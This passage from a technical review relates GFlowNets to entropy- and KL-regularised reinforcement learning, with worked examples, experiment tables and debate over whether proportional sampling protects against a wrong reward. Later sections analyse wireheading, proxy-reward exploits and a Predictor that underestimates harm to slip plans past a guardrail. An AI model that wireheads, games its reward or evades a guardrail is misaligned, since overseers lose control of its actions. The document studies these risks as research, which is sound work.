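Tiapkin and colleagues fix a backward policy P_B and set λ to 1. The reward is log P_B(s|s') for each step from s to s' and log R(x) for stopping at x. They prove that the optimal soft policy for these rewards is the GFlowNet's forward policy. The soft values are the logarithms of the flows, with V(s) = log F(s) and Q(s,s') = log F(s→s').

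In the example, take the uniform backward policy. {a} and {b} each have one parent, so the first step earns log 1 = 0. {a,b} has two parents, so the step into it earns log 1/2 = −log 2. Working backwards from the finished objects:

- V({a,b}) = log 2, the reward for stopping there.
- V({a}) = log[exp(0) + exp(−log 2 + log 2)] = log 2, and V({b}) is the same.
- V(start) = log(2 + 2) = log 4.

The policy picks each letter first with probability 2/4 and then stops with probability 1/2. It produces the three sets with the correct probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The values are the logarithms of 2, 2 and 4, the flows that solved the flow equations.

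Tiapkin and colleagues prove the general result by working backwards through the states in this way, but a shorter proof uses the trajectory probabilities. With the extra rewards, each trajectory ending at x has a probability proportional to R(x) times its backward probability. The backward probabilities of the trajectories to x sum to 1, so x appears in proportion to R(x) however many trajectories lead to it. The theorem also gives a reason for the logarithms in GFlowNet losses, which earlier papers had justified only on numerical grounds.

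To sample in proportion to R², we set λ to 1/2 and multiply the step rewards by λ. Changing λ alone would square the backward probabilities along with the reward. Each of the two paths to {a,b} would then have a weight of 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as {a} and {b}, so {a,b} would appear half the time instead of two thirds.

Two other groups found related corrections at about the same time. Deleu and colleagues prove that only the total reward along a trajectory matters, so the correction can be spread over the steps in any way, and partial objects can have rewards too. *Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) gives no reward for the steps and a final reward of log R(x) − log n(x), where n(x) is the number of orders in which x can be built. In the example, the final reward for {a,b} is then log 2 − log 2 = 0, and the soft values are again log 2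 and log 4.

The number of building orders, n(s), is the sum of n over the parents of s. But most problems have far too many states to compute this exactly, and the counts can be enormous: the far corner of a 64 × 64 grid has about 6 × 10^36 building orders. Mohammadpour and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate log n. Because log n is the soft value function of the reversed problem, in which a builder takes objects apart and every reward is zero, the same algorithms can learn it.

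What about a policy that isn't optimal? Its soft value at the start is the average of log R(x) + Σ log P_B − Σ log π over its trajectories. Tiapkin and colleagues show that this equals

V^π(start) = log Z − KL(π‖P_B)

where the KL divergence compares the policy's trajectories with those of a correct sampler, which have probability R(x)/Z times their backward probability. In the example, the naive policy has a value of 1.330 under the corrected rewards, compared with log 4 = 1.386 for the best policy, so its KL divergence is 0.057. The divergence between the distributions of finished objects can never exceed the divergence between trajectories. A policy that is nearly optimal as reinforcement learning is therefore also nearly correct as a sampler.

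### The same losses under older names

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a loss of the same form four years before the first GFlowNet paper. Their method, path consistency learning (PCL), uses the fact that an optimal soft policy satisfies the following equation on any stretch of a trajectory from s_m to s_n:

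V(s_m) − V(s_n) = Σ [ r(s,s') − λ log π(s'|s) ]

They also prove the converse, that a policy and a value function that satisfy this equation at every single step must be optimal. PCL trains both by minimising the squared difference between the equation's two sides. Because the equation holds on any path, the training data can include old trajectories. Nachum and colleagues drew most of these with probability proportional to the exponential of the trajectory's reward.

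If we set λ = 1, V = log F and r = log P_B, the squared difference becomes the subtrajectory balance loss. Deleu and colleagues prove that for any λ the two losses differ only by a factor of λ². For whole trajectories, with log R(x) as the final reward and V(start) = log Z, PCL becomes TB.

Detailed balance also has a counterpart, the "dueling" soft Q-network. A soft Q-network learns Q(s,s') by regression on r(s,s') + V(s'). In the dueling version, one part of the network estimates V(s) and another estimates how much better or worse each step is than the alternatives. Tiapkin and colleagues substitute log F(s) + log P_F(s'|s) for Q(s,s') and get the detailed balance loss with a fixed backward policy. The remaining differences are that Q-networks usually learn from a buffer of old steps, and that they take V(s') from an older copy of the network to keep training stable.

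TB corresponds to a policy gradient when the trajectories come from the current policy. A policy-gradient method makes each sampled trajectory more or less likely according to how far its return exceeds a baseline. With the corrected rewards and the entropy bonus, the return is log R(x) + Σ log P_B − Σ log P_F, and TB squares the difference between log Z and this return. The average TB gradient is therefore twice the policy gradient with the sign reversed, and log Z is the baseline. With on-policy data, a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so a wrong estimate of Z adds noise to the forward policy's updates but no bias.

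| GFlowNet | Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| log F(s) | Soft value V(s) |
| log F(s→s') | Soft Q-value Q(s,s') |
| log P_B(s\|s') | Reward for a step |
| log R(x) | Reward for stopping |
| Subtrajectory balance | Path consistency learning |
| Detailed balance | Dueling soft Q-network |
| On-policy TB | Policy gradient with baseline log Z |

Deleu and colleagues checked these pairings on three tasks. The largest was building evolutionary trees that need few mutations. A correct sampler's log-probability for a tree should increase linearly with the tree's score, so they measured the correlation between the two on 1,000 trees for each of six datasets. The last column shows SAC, which has no GFlowNet counterpart.

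| Dataset | TB | PCL | Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Losses in the same pair differ by at most 0.05, while TB and detailed balance differ by 0.28 on the third dataset. The results depended much more on whether a loss applies to single steps or whole trajectories than on which field it came from.

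### Why PPO and SAC did badly in 2021

In the 2021 grid experiments, PPO and SAC did much worse than the GFlowNet. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to two differences in the set-up. PPO ran with λ below 1 and SAC adjusted its λ during training, although the reduction requires λ = 1. Neither algorithm received a reward for the intermediate steps, so nothing corrected for the number of building orders. Both therefore had a different target distribution from the GFlowNet. In the three-set example, training with λ = 1/2 and log R as the only reward would produce {a,b} 80% of the time instead of the correct 50%.

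Tiapkin and colleagues tested how well reinforcement learning does with the right rewards by training a soft Q-network and a variant called Munchausen DQN. The variant adds a fraction of the log-probability of the last step to the learning target, which discourages sudden changes in the policy. The added term also weakens the entropy bonus, so with a fraction of 0.15, they compensated by setting λ to 1/0.85 (about 1.18).

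On two- and four-dimensional grids, Munchausen DQN approached the target distribution faster than TB, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance when all of them used a uniform backward policy. When the GFlowNet losses could learn their backward policy, subtrajectory balance was faster than Munchausen DQN in some cases, but TB and detailed balance were still slower. With λ fixed at 1 and the step rewards added, SAC now worked too, although it was usually slower than the Q-networks.

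On the molecule task, Munchausen DQN matched the rewards better than TB and detailed balance and about as well as subtrajectory balance, and it found more modes than all three. On the third task, filling in a string of 120 bits in any order, it did about as well as the best GFlowNet losses, except in one setting where subtrajectory balance did better.

These results show that reinforcement learning can sample well from such spaces, but they are weaker evidence that it does so better than GFlowNet losses. On molecules, Munchausen DQN used the dueling architecture, which makes its loss very similar to detailed balance. Part of its lead may therefore come from extras that the GFlowNet losses didn't have, such as a buffer that replays the steps with the largest errors. Tiapkin and colleagues tested this on the grids with a soft Q-network without the buffer or a loss that limits large updates.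 It learned faster than the full versions in two dimensions but more slowly in four. They don't report running PPO with corrected rewards, so their explanation for PPO rests on the theory.

The reduction also lets researchers apply other reinforcement learning tools to flow networks. *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) uses it to add tree search, the technique game-playing programs use to look ahead before choosing a move.

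### The same problem as variational inference

*GFlowNets and variational inference* (Malkin, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) and *A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks* (Zimmermann, Lindsten and colleagues, 2022) had meanwhile connected GFlowNets with variational inference. Both papers fit the forward policy to a target defined by the backward policy and the reward. As the previous section noted, on-policy TB follows the gradient of the reverse KL divergence between the forward policy and this target.

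This agrees with the reinforcement learning account. The soft value is log Z minus that same KL divergence, and log Z is constant, so maximising the value minimises the divergence. The three literatures describe the same optimisation problem, at least when the backward policy is fixed and the data come from the current policy.

Papers still disagree about which training method to use. Malkin and colleagues found that trajectory balance (TB) approximated the target better than directly minimising the KL divergence in either direction, especially when high rewards were rare. By contrast, *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) reports that minimising a range of divergences often trained GFlowNets faster than the usual losses did.

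*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) shows that losses with the same target can behave differently in training. For each member of a large family of divergences, it derives a loss that follows the divergence's gradient on-policy and has the correct sampler as its minimum off-policy. TB is the loss for reverse KL. On a grid with four modes, a sampler trained with the forward-KL loss found the modes faster than one trained with TB, while one trained with a loss based on the Pearson divergence got stuck on the first mode it found. All three losses have the same optimum, so the differences come entirely from training.

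### A reference model in place of entropy

When researchers fine-tune a language model, they usually don't want it to be as random as possible, because almost all random text is nonsense. They want it to stay close to a reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. KL-regularised reinforcement learning therefore maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

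J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ KL(π‖π_ref)

We can find the optimum by writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −λ Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ)) ] = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π\*)

where

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

and Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ). Since λ log Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when the last KL divergence is zero, which means π = π\*. If π_ref is uniform, the penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant, and we are back to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

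The reference model can matter more than the reward. The objects A, B and C from the first section have rewards R of 5, 4 and 1. With r = log R, λ = 1 and a uniform reference model, the optimal distribution is 50% A, 40% B and 10% C. If the reference model instead produces A 10% of the time, B 80% and C 10%, the optimal distribution is 13% A, 84% B and 3% C. B then appears more than six times as often as A, even though A has the highest reward.

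Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in 2022 that this is better understood as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the likelihood, and π\* is the posterior. In the example, we can shift the rewards so that the likelihoods of A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0.2. If a judge accepts each answer with that probability, 76% of the reference model's answers are accepted. Of these, 13% are A, 84% are B and 3% are C, the same proportions as in π\*. Dividing J by λ gives the evidence lower bound, the standard objective of variational inference.

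Korbak and colleagues conclude that one should choose the target distribution first and the training method second. They add that some useful ways of matching a target are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. So the equivalence can equally well support the view that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. It also doesn't establish whether the target is good, and with a small λ, π\* can be almost as narrow as under pure maximisation.

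GFlowNet researchers reached the same target with a loss called relative trajectory balance, in which the reference model's trajectory probabilities replace the backward policy. Siddarth Venkatraman and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and reported that KL-regularised reinforcement learning gave inaccurate results by comparison. In their example, the model had to reweight a reference distribution of 25 clusters of points. Relative trajectory balance recovered the right weights, while the reinforcement learning method missed some of the clusters.

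Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, proved that the relative trajectory balance loss equals the loss in *Trust-PCL* (2017) up to a constant factor. Trust-PCL is a version of path consistency learning with an added penalty for moving away from an earlier policy. Deleu and colleagues also traced the missing clusters to the reward. Its total along a trajectory did not equal the intended score of the final point, so the comparison had given reinforcement learning a different target distribution, as in 2021. With the right reward, a simple policy-gradient method recovered the clusters as accurately as relative trajectory balance did.

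This equivalence holds without correcting for the number of orders in which an object can be built. A trajectory's optimal probability is its probability under the reference model times exp(r/λ)/Z. The reference probabilities of all the trajectories to an object add up to the reference model's probability of that object, so having more trajectories does not in itself make an object more likely.

### What the reduction leaves open

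If a GFlowNet and a soft reinforcement learner have the same optimum, they share any benefit of the target distribution. Any advantage specific to GFlowNets would then have to come from how they are trained. Those who consider the two methods distinct can point to the backward policy and to off-policy losses.

The backward policy P_B is fixed in advance in the reinforcement learning problem, and the optimal value can't be used to choose one because it is the same for every P_B. In the example, V(start) is log 4 no matter how P_B divides the flow into {a,b} between that state's two parents.

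The choice of backward policy can still affect what training finds. Mohammadpour and colleagues show that P_B(s|s') = n(s)/n(s'), which makes all the building orders of an object equally likely, gives the most random forward policy that samples correctly. They compared it with other backward policies on two molecule tasks. All of them found about the same number of modes on the docking task from 2021. On QM9, where the builder assembles small molecules as graphs, training with this backward policy found about 71,000 modes above a high threshold, compared with 60,000 for a learned one and 53,000 for a uniform one.

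Soft Q-learning with the log n correction found 64,000, and its weakness shows a difference between the two formulations. If the network estimates n({a,b}) as 3 instead of 2, the corrected reward is wrong, and the optimal policy produces {a,b} 40% of the time instead of 50%. A GFlowNet uses the estimates only to set its backward policy. Any backward policy whose probabilities add up to 1 is valid, so errors in n don't change the target.

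Learned backward policies fit the reduction less well, because P_B determines the rewards, so learning it changes them during training. Tiapkin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their theory. In their grid experiments, learning the backward policy sped up convergence for the GFlowNet losses but not for Munchausen DQN. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) also notes that the equivalences assume a fixed backward policy. Its method trains P_B to make the forward policy's trajectories more likely.

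The formula for the soft value suggests why this is reasonable. For a given forward policy, the backward policy affects the soft value only through the average of Σ log P_B, so raising that average reduces the same KL divergence that the forward policy is trained to reduce. Updates to either policy therefore improve a shared objective, even though the reward is no longer fixed. This brings learned backward policies closer to reinforcement learning, although in the ordinary problem the environment sets the rewards.

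Off-policy training is a weaker argument for a separate method. It does distinguish TB from ordinary policy gradients, which have to reweight data from other sources. Fawkes and Hartford fine-tuned language models on answers 50 training steps out of date. GRPO, a common reward-maximising method for language models, could not train with such a delay, while the family of losses they studied worked without reweighting. But this advantage comes from the type of loss, whichever field developed it. Path consistency learning had the same property in 2017, and Fawkes and Hartford point out that the developers of the Kimi K2 language model use a close relative of TB, with the average reward of a batch of answers in place of log Z.

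*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He et al., 2024) connects GFlowNets to reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus. It starts from policy evaluation, which only measures how much reward a fixed policy collects on average. The policy it evaluates chooses every available step with equal probability. A footnote in the 2021 paper had already mentioned that flows are equivalent to the action values of some policy in a modified problem.

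The link is exact if we divide each object's reward by u(x), the probability that the random policy produces x. Let V(s) be the average of this adjusted reward over random continuations from s, and suppose a new policy chooses each step in proportion to V of the next state. If s offers A(s) steps, V(s) is the average of the next values, so the new policy moves to s' with probability V(s')/[A(s)V(s)]. When we multiply these probabilities along a trajectory to x, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the trajectory's probability under the random policy times [R(x)/u(x)]/V(start). Summing over all trajectories to x gives u(x) × [R(x)/u(x)]/V(start) = R(x)/V(start), so V(start) is Z and the new policy samples in proportion to reward.

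In the three-set example, the random policy produces {a} and {b} with probability 1/4 each and {a,b} with probability 1/2. The adjusted rewards are 1/(1/4) = 4 for {a} and for {b}, and 2/(1/2) = 4 for {a,b}, so every state has a value of 4. The new builder therefore chooses evenly at each state, as the random policy does, so the random policy is already the correct sampler.

The method is practical only if u(x) is easy to compute. If each object can be built in only one order, u(x) is the product of 1/A(s) along the only path to x. If objects can be built in several orders and the backward policy is uniform, u(x) is one divided by the product of A(s)/B(s') along a path to x, provided that product is the same for every such path. Here B(s') is the number of parents of s'.

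This condition holds in the three-set example but fails in many other graphs. On the two-dimensional grid, for example, two routes to the point (2,1) start with a step to the right. One then goes right again through (2,0), which has one parent, and the other goes up through (1,1), which has two. Their products therefore differ by a factor of two, and u(x) again requires a sum over building orders.

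## The case that proportional sampling guards against a wrong reward

GFlowNets and entropy-regularised learners can have the same target distribution, so most arguments that randomness protects against a wrong reward apply to both. However, each argument needs its own assumptions, and one argument supports a distribution other than R(x)/Z.

### Hedging across modes

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2021 that variety among the candidates matters most when the test that scores them is uncertain, as docking is. They found that maximising the score often led to one or very few good molecules, so a single flaw in the score could spoil a whole batch.

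Suppose ten modes have equally high scores, but each has only a 20% chance of being as good as its score. A batch from a single mode then has a 20% chance of containing a good molecule. If the modes fail independently, a batch that covers all ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10). The expected number of good molecules is the same in both cases. Covering many modes therefore helps someone who needs at least one success and can recognise it in a later test. It doesn't help when people use every output untested, as with a chatbot that answers each question once.

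Independence is a strong assumption, because a docking program might be wrong about all ten modes for the same reason, such as an inaccurate model of the protein's pocket. Suppose this happens half the time, and that otherwise each mode has a 40% chance of being good. Each mode still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that the batch contains a success drops from 89% to just under 50%. Adding more modes can't raise it above 50%.

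The genuine modes must also score close to the top. If an artefact scores twice as high as each of ten genuine modes, it gets 17% of the draws at β = 1. At β = 10, the exponent used for the GFlowNet in the 2021 molecule experiments, it gets 99%.

Other methods can also hedge against a wrong reward. Bengio and colleagues mention batch Bayesian optimisation, which explicitly chooses a varied set of candidates. They argue for sampling partly because its computation grows only in proportion to the batch size, whereas methods that compare candidates in pairs need about five billion comparisons for a batch of 100,000.

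A varied batch can also improve the proxy if chemists retrain it after each round of tests. If the batch comes from one mode, retraining mostly corrects the proxy's scores for that mode, and the next round may move to another peak that the proxy overrates. A batch from ten modes can expose errors in all of them in one round.

### Searching for an unknown goal

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider an agent that doesn't know its goal but may keep trying until it succeeds. In one of their examples, a physician doesn't know which illness a patient has. The physician prescribes a drug, and the patient comes back a week later if it fails. The physician aims to cure the patient in as few visits as possible.

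Let p(x) be the belief that drug x is the right one, and π(x) the probability of prescribing x at each visit. If x is right, the cure takes 1/π(x) visits on average, so the expected number is Σ p(x)/π(x). To minimise this subject to Σ π(x) = 1, we add a multiplier μ for the constraint and set the derivative to zero:

−p(x)/π(x)² + μ = 0

π(x) = √p(x) / Σ √p(x′)

The best policy therefore samples in proportion to the square root of the belief. For beliefs of 50%, 40% and 10% in drugs A, B and C, the alternatives compare as follows:

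| Policy | A | B | C | Expected visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest drug | 100% | 0% | 0% | Infinite |
| Proportional to p² | 59.5% | 38.1% | 2.4% | 6.1 |
| Proportional to p | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 3 |
| All drugs equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3 |
| Proportional to √p | 42.7% | 38.2% | 19.1% | 2.7 |

Always prescribing A takes infinitely many visits on average because it never cures a patient who needs B or C. But sampling in proportion to p does no better than ignoring the beliefs, whatever they are, because its average number of visits, Σ p(x)/p(x), equals the number of options.

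So the result supports randomness but not proportional sampling. If the reward is p itself, the best exponent is β = 1/2, whereas practitioners usually set β above 1. Sampling in proportion to R is optimal only for someone who thinks each object is the right one with probability proportional to R². Eysenbach and Levine point out that every entropy-regularised policy is optimal for some belief of this kind. They concede that their proof doesn't show how to obtain the reward that fits a given problem. In their simulations with five options, the learner converged on the best policy, but they had computed its reward as ½ log p from the known belief.

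The derivation also assumes that the policy stays the same after each failure. A physician who remembers which drugs have failed would try A, then B, then C, and need only 1.6 visits on average. The square-root rule suits a searcher that can't remember its failures, and only if a failed attempt does no harm beyond the lost time.

### A worst case over rewards

A more general argument treats the error in the reward as chosen by an imagined adversary. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that the entropy-regularised objective equals a policy's expected reward under the worst reward function in a certain set. The policy that maximises this objective therefore has the highest guaranteed expected reward, provided the true reward is in the set. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues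 (2022) derive a version for KL-regularised learning that is easier to interpret.

Take a single choice of an answer y, with measured reward r(y), true reward r̃(y) and reference model π_ref. The adversary may choose any r̃ for which

Σ π_ref(y) exp([r(y) − r̃(y)]/λ) ≤ 1

For any policy π, we can write the average error as

Σ π(y)[r(y) − r̃(y)] = λ KL(π‖π_ref) + λ Σ π(y) log { π_ref(y) exp([r(y) − r̃(y)]/λ) / π(y) }

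Because the logarithm is concave, the last sum is at most the logarithm of the left side of the constraint, which is zero or less. Therefore

Σ π(y) r̃(y) ≥ Σ π(y) r(y) − λ KL(π‖π_ref)

The right side is the objective of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The adversary can lower the true reward to this value by choosing r(y) − r̃(y) = λ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The objective is therefore the worst-case true reward, and π\*, the policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ), maximises it.

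The policy that produces A, B and C 50%, 40% and 10% of the time is optimal for r = log R, λ = 1 and a uniform reference model. Against this policy, the adversary gives all three the same true value, 3.33 on the scale of R, so the original reward was too high for A and B and too low for C. The policy's guaranteed average reward is log 3.33, or 1.20. A policy that always produces A is guaranteed only log 5 − log 3, or 0.51.

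How large an error does the guarantee cover? No term in the constraint can be negative, so none can exceed 1. This gives

r(y) − r̃(y) ≤ λ log(1/π_ref(y))

With λ = 0.1, the guarantee allows the reward to overrate an answer by at most 1.38 if the reference model gives that answer once in a million times, and by at most 0.23 if the model gives it one time in ten. If a group of answers shares an error, the limit depends on the group's combined probability in the same way. The guarantee is therefore weakest for common faults, such as a scorer that favors long answers when a tenth of the reference model's answers are long. It also weakens as λ shrinks. At λ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call commonly used, the limits are 0.014 and 0.0023.

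The constraint also allows the measured reward to overrate an answer only if it underrates some other answer. The terms already add up to 1 when the measured reward is exactly right. If it overrates one answer and is right about all the others, the sum exceeds 1 and the true reward is outside the set.

The guarantee weakens gradually outside the set. If the sum is K instead of 1, the same derivation shows that the guaranteed reward falls by λ log K. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, with λ = 0.1 and every other reward correct, overrating the answer by 1 lowers the guarantee by only 0.002, but overrating it by 2 lowers it by 0.62. The theorem therefore offers useful protection against moderate errors on rare answers, but little against common errors or very large ones, which matter most when the reward error is heavy-tailed.

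With a plain entropy bonus, the guarantee is less useful. The constraint becomes Σ exp([r(y) − r̃(y)]/λ) ≤ 1, without π_ref. No term can exceed 1, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the measured reward overrates even one answer. As Brekelmans and colleagues point out, the policy is robust only to rewards that are higher than the measured ones. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model avoids this problem without changing the optimal policy.

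Eysenbach and Levine also tested their 2021 theory on four simulated control tasks, scoring each policy by the worst-case reward, r − log π. Entropy-regularised learning scored well, and standard reinforcement learning did not. But the average of r − log π is the entropy-regularised objective, so the test mainly confirms that the algorithm optimises its own objective.

Their robot simulations are more informative about practical robustness, although they changed the environment and not the reward. In one, a robot had to put a peg in a hole after a search algorithm moved the hole to the worst nearby position. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularised policy still succeeded, apparently because it had learned several routes. Both policies failed when the hole moved farther. Eysenbach and Levine stress that this robustness requires a relatively large entropy weight.

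The set of rewards in the theorem depends on π_ref and λ, but not on how well anyone measured the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses a similar adversary to lower the reward specifically where it is uncertain. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a score learned from people's judgements. For each answer, the adversary may replace the believed distribution of the true score with a worse one, but pays a KL cost with weight τ for doing so. The adjusted reward is

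−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

and it never exceeds the average score. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the adjusted reward is m − σ²/(2τ). With τ = 1, an answer with a score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 drops to 3. An answer with a score of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 drops only to 3.875, so it now ranks higher. Ordinary KL regularisation has no access to σ and can't make this distinction. The adjustment helps only if the estimate of σ is itself large at the exploited peaks.

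### Changing the update rule

Turner and Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attribute collapse to how rewards change the policy. Many policy-gradient methods compare each reward with a running estimate of the average reward, and raise or lower the chosen action's logit (its unnormalised log-probability) by the difference. In their example, a language model earns 1 for completing a sentence with "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". Each "party" lowers the running estimate, so the next "wedding" again earns more than the estimate. The logit for "wedding" can therefore grow without limit, even though the rewards never change.

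Turner proposed comparing each reward with an estimate for the action that the model actually took, and called the difference the action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE. The first "wedding" adds 1 to that word's logit. The estimate for "wedding" is now 1, so later ones add nothing. If the estimates start at zero, each action gains a total equal to its reward, and the policy settles at

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a))

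where π₀ is the policy before training. This is also the optimum of KL-regularised learning with λ = 1 and π₀ as the reference model. If the estimate moves only a fraction α of the way towards each new reward, the total gain is r/α, so the learning rate α plays the part of λ.

Turner and Einhorn apply this to wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. In their example, eating pizza earns a reward of 10 and wireheading earns 100. The policy starts by choosing pizza 1% of the time and wireheading 99% of the time. The standard rule drives the probability of pizza to zero. Turner and Einhorn write that ACTDE instead settles at about 0.02% pizza and 99.98% wireheading, and conclude that it doesn't collapse onto wireheading.

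The formula gives pizza a much smaller probability, 1/(1 + e^90) or about 8 × 10^-40 from an even start, and about 8 × 10^-42 from the 99-to-1 start. A probability of 0.02% from an even start would require the rewards to differ by about 8.5 instead of 90. Giving pizza even a 1% chance would require a λ of about 20, and a one-unit difference between two ordinary rewards would then change the odds by only 5%.

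A policy trained with ACTDE would thus choose wireheading every time in practice. The finite logits may still be useful, because later training could in principle reverse them. Turner also doubts that practical algorithms would often try wireheading during training. But if they never tried it, the standard rule wouldn't reinforce it either.

The experiments were small and their results were mixed. Einhorn trained a three-layer transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. PPO immediately learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which was the best strategy. ACTDE kept a mixture of strategies, but the results varied between runs. Turner and Einhorn suspected that it was slowly drifting towards choosing both moves equally often, in which case the policy would eventually ignore the reward. They also tried to compare the methods on language models playing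 text adventures, but the models couldn't learn the game.

Some readers disputed the diagnosis. One attributed the trouble in the example to a fixed learning rate, and collapse more generally to too little exploration. Another objected that collapse is sometimes desirable, as when a warehouse robot earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for an action that might injure a coworker. With λ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the limiting policy would choose the dangerous action about once in 24,000 decisions. Turner replied that rewards shape how a system makes decisions and need not specify what is best, so training it to reason correctly doesn't require unlimited reinforcement. Even if that is true, a policy that randomises still does worse than one that always takes the best action when the reward is right.

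### Sampling explanations instead of actions

Yoshua Bengio's recent safety proposals apply proportional sampling to hypotheses about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. One part generates theories, and another answers questions by averaging over them. The theories should follow the Bayesian posterior, in which each theory's probability is proportional to its prior probability, which is higher for simpler theories, times the probability it assigns to the observed data. In GFlowNet terms, this product is the reward R, and Z is its sum over all theories.

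Here β = 1 is the right exponent, because R is already an unnormalised probability. Suppose a safety instruction has two possible readings, with posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%. A proposed action is harmless under the first reading but has a 50% chance of causing harm under the second. Averaging over both gives a 15% risk, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% rejects the action. A system that commits to the more likely reading estimates zero risk and accepts it. With β = 10, the estimated risk is 0.01%, so the guardrail also accepts the action.

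Bengio and colleagues liken this contrast to the one between reward maximisation and reward matching, and say that some entropy-regularised objectives share the advantage. They also warn that a planner using a single best-fitting model of the world may find "false treasures", rewards that exist in the model but not in reality.

This protection depends on the sampler finding the dangerous reading. The 2025 paper names GFlowNets as one way to approximate the posterior, but acknowledges that a trained sampler can miss whole modes. Nobody can be sure that it has found all the good theories without trying every possible one. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing human scientific theories as hypotheses to evaluate. They add that researchers have so far used these methods only for short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the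 leading AI models.

By 2026, GFlowNets had a less prominent role. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the Scientist AI. The central component, the Predictor, still approximates a Bayesian posterior, now over statements in ordinary language. The paper's outline of the design doesn't name GFlowNets, but it includes an amortised sampler, the "Explainer", which proposes statements relevant to a question. As a parallel, the paper cites work that fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet objective to sample chains of reasoning. LawZero's research page also doesn't mention GFlowNets; it describes a generator subordinate to a neutral estimator.

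The safety argument now rests mainly on a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, under which training may not reward, rank or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The Predictor can forecast the effects of an action, but training doesn't reward it for causing them. The data also separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it.

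A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently over many queries to get a harmful plan past a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability that training produces such a Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training makes some more likely than others. The second is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

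The bound is only as strong as the arguments that its two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first factor, the share, is small because coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likewise argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The second factor should be small because no direct training signal favours harmful outcomes, although dangerous Predictors might have some feature in common that training favours.

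This approach avoids a wrong reward for outcomes by having no such reward, whereas proportional sampling keeps the reward and samples in proportion to it. Errors can still enter through the prior or the data. The safety case does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built on top of the Predictor. Such agents would still need goals, and whoever specified those goals could get them wrong.

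## The case that proportional sampling does not fix a wrong reward

Sceptics argue that proportional sampling can dilute an error in the reward but can't remove it. The share of samples that come from an exploited region E is

P(E) = Σ R(x)^β / Z

where the sum runs over the objects in E, and Z is the same sum over all objects. A region can take a large share because its scores are high or because it contains many objects. At β = 1, a thousand exploits with a reward of 10 take as many samples as a hundred exploits with a reward of 100.

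### A million outputs

Suppose that a model can produce 1,000,000 outputs. Of these, 999,000 are mediocre and have a reward of 1, and 990 are good and have a reward of 10. The last 10 are exploits, which are worthless but have a proxy reward of 100. A maximiser produces only exploits. A proportional sampler produces:

| β | Mediocre | Good | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
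| 1 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2.5 | 43.2% | 13.5% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |

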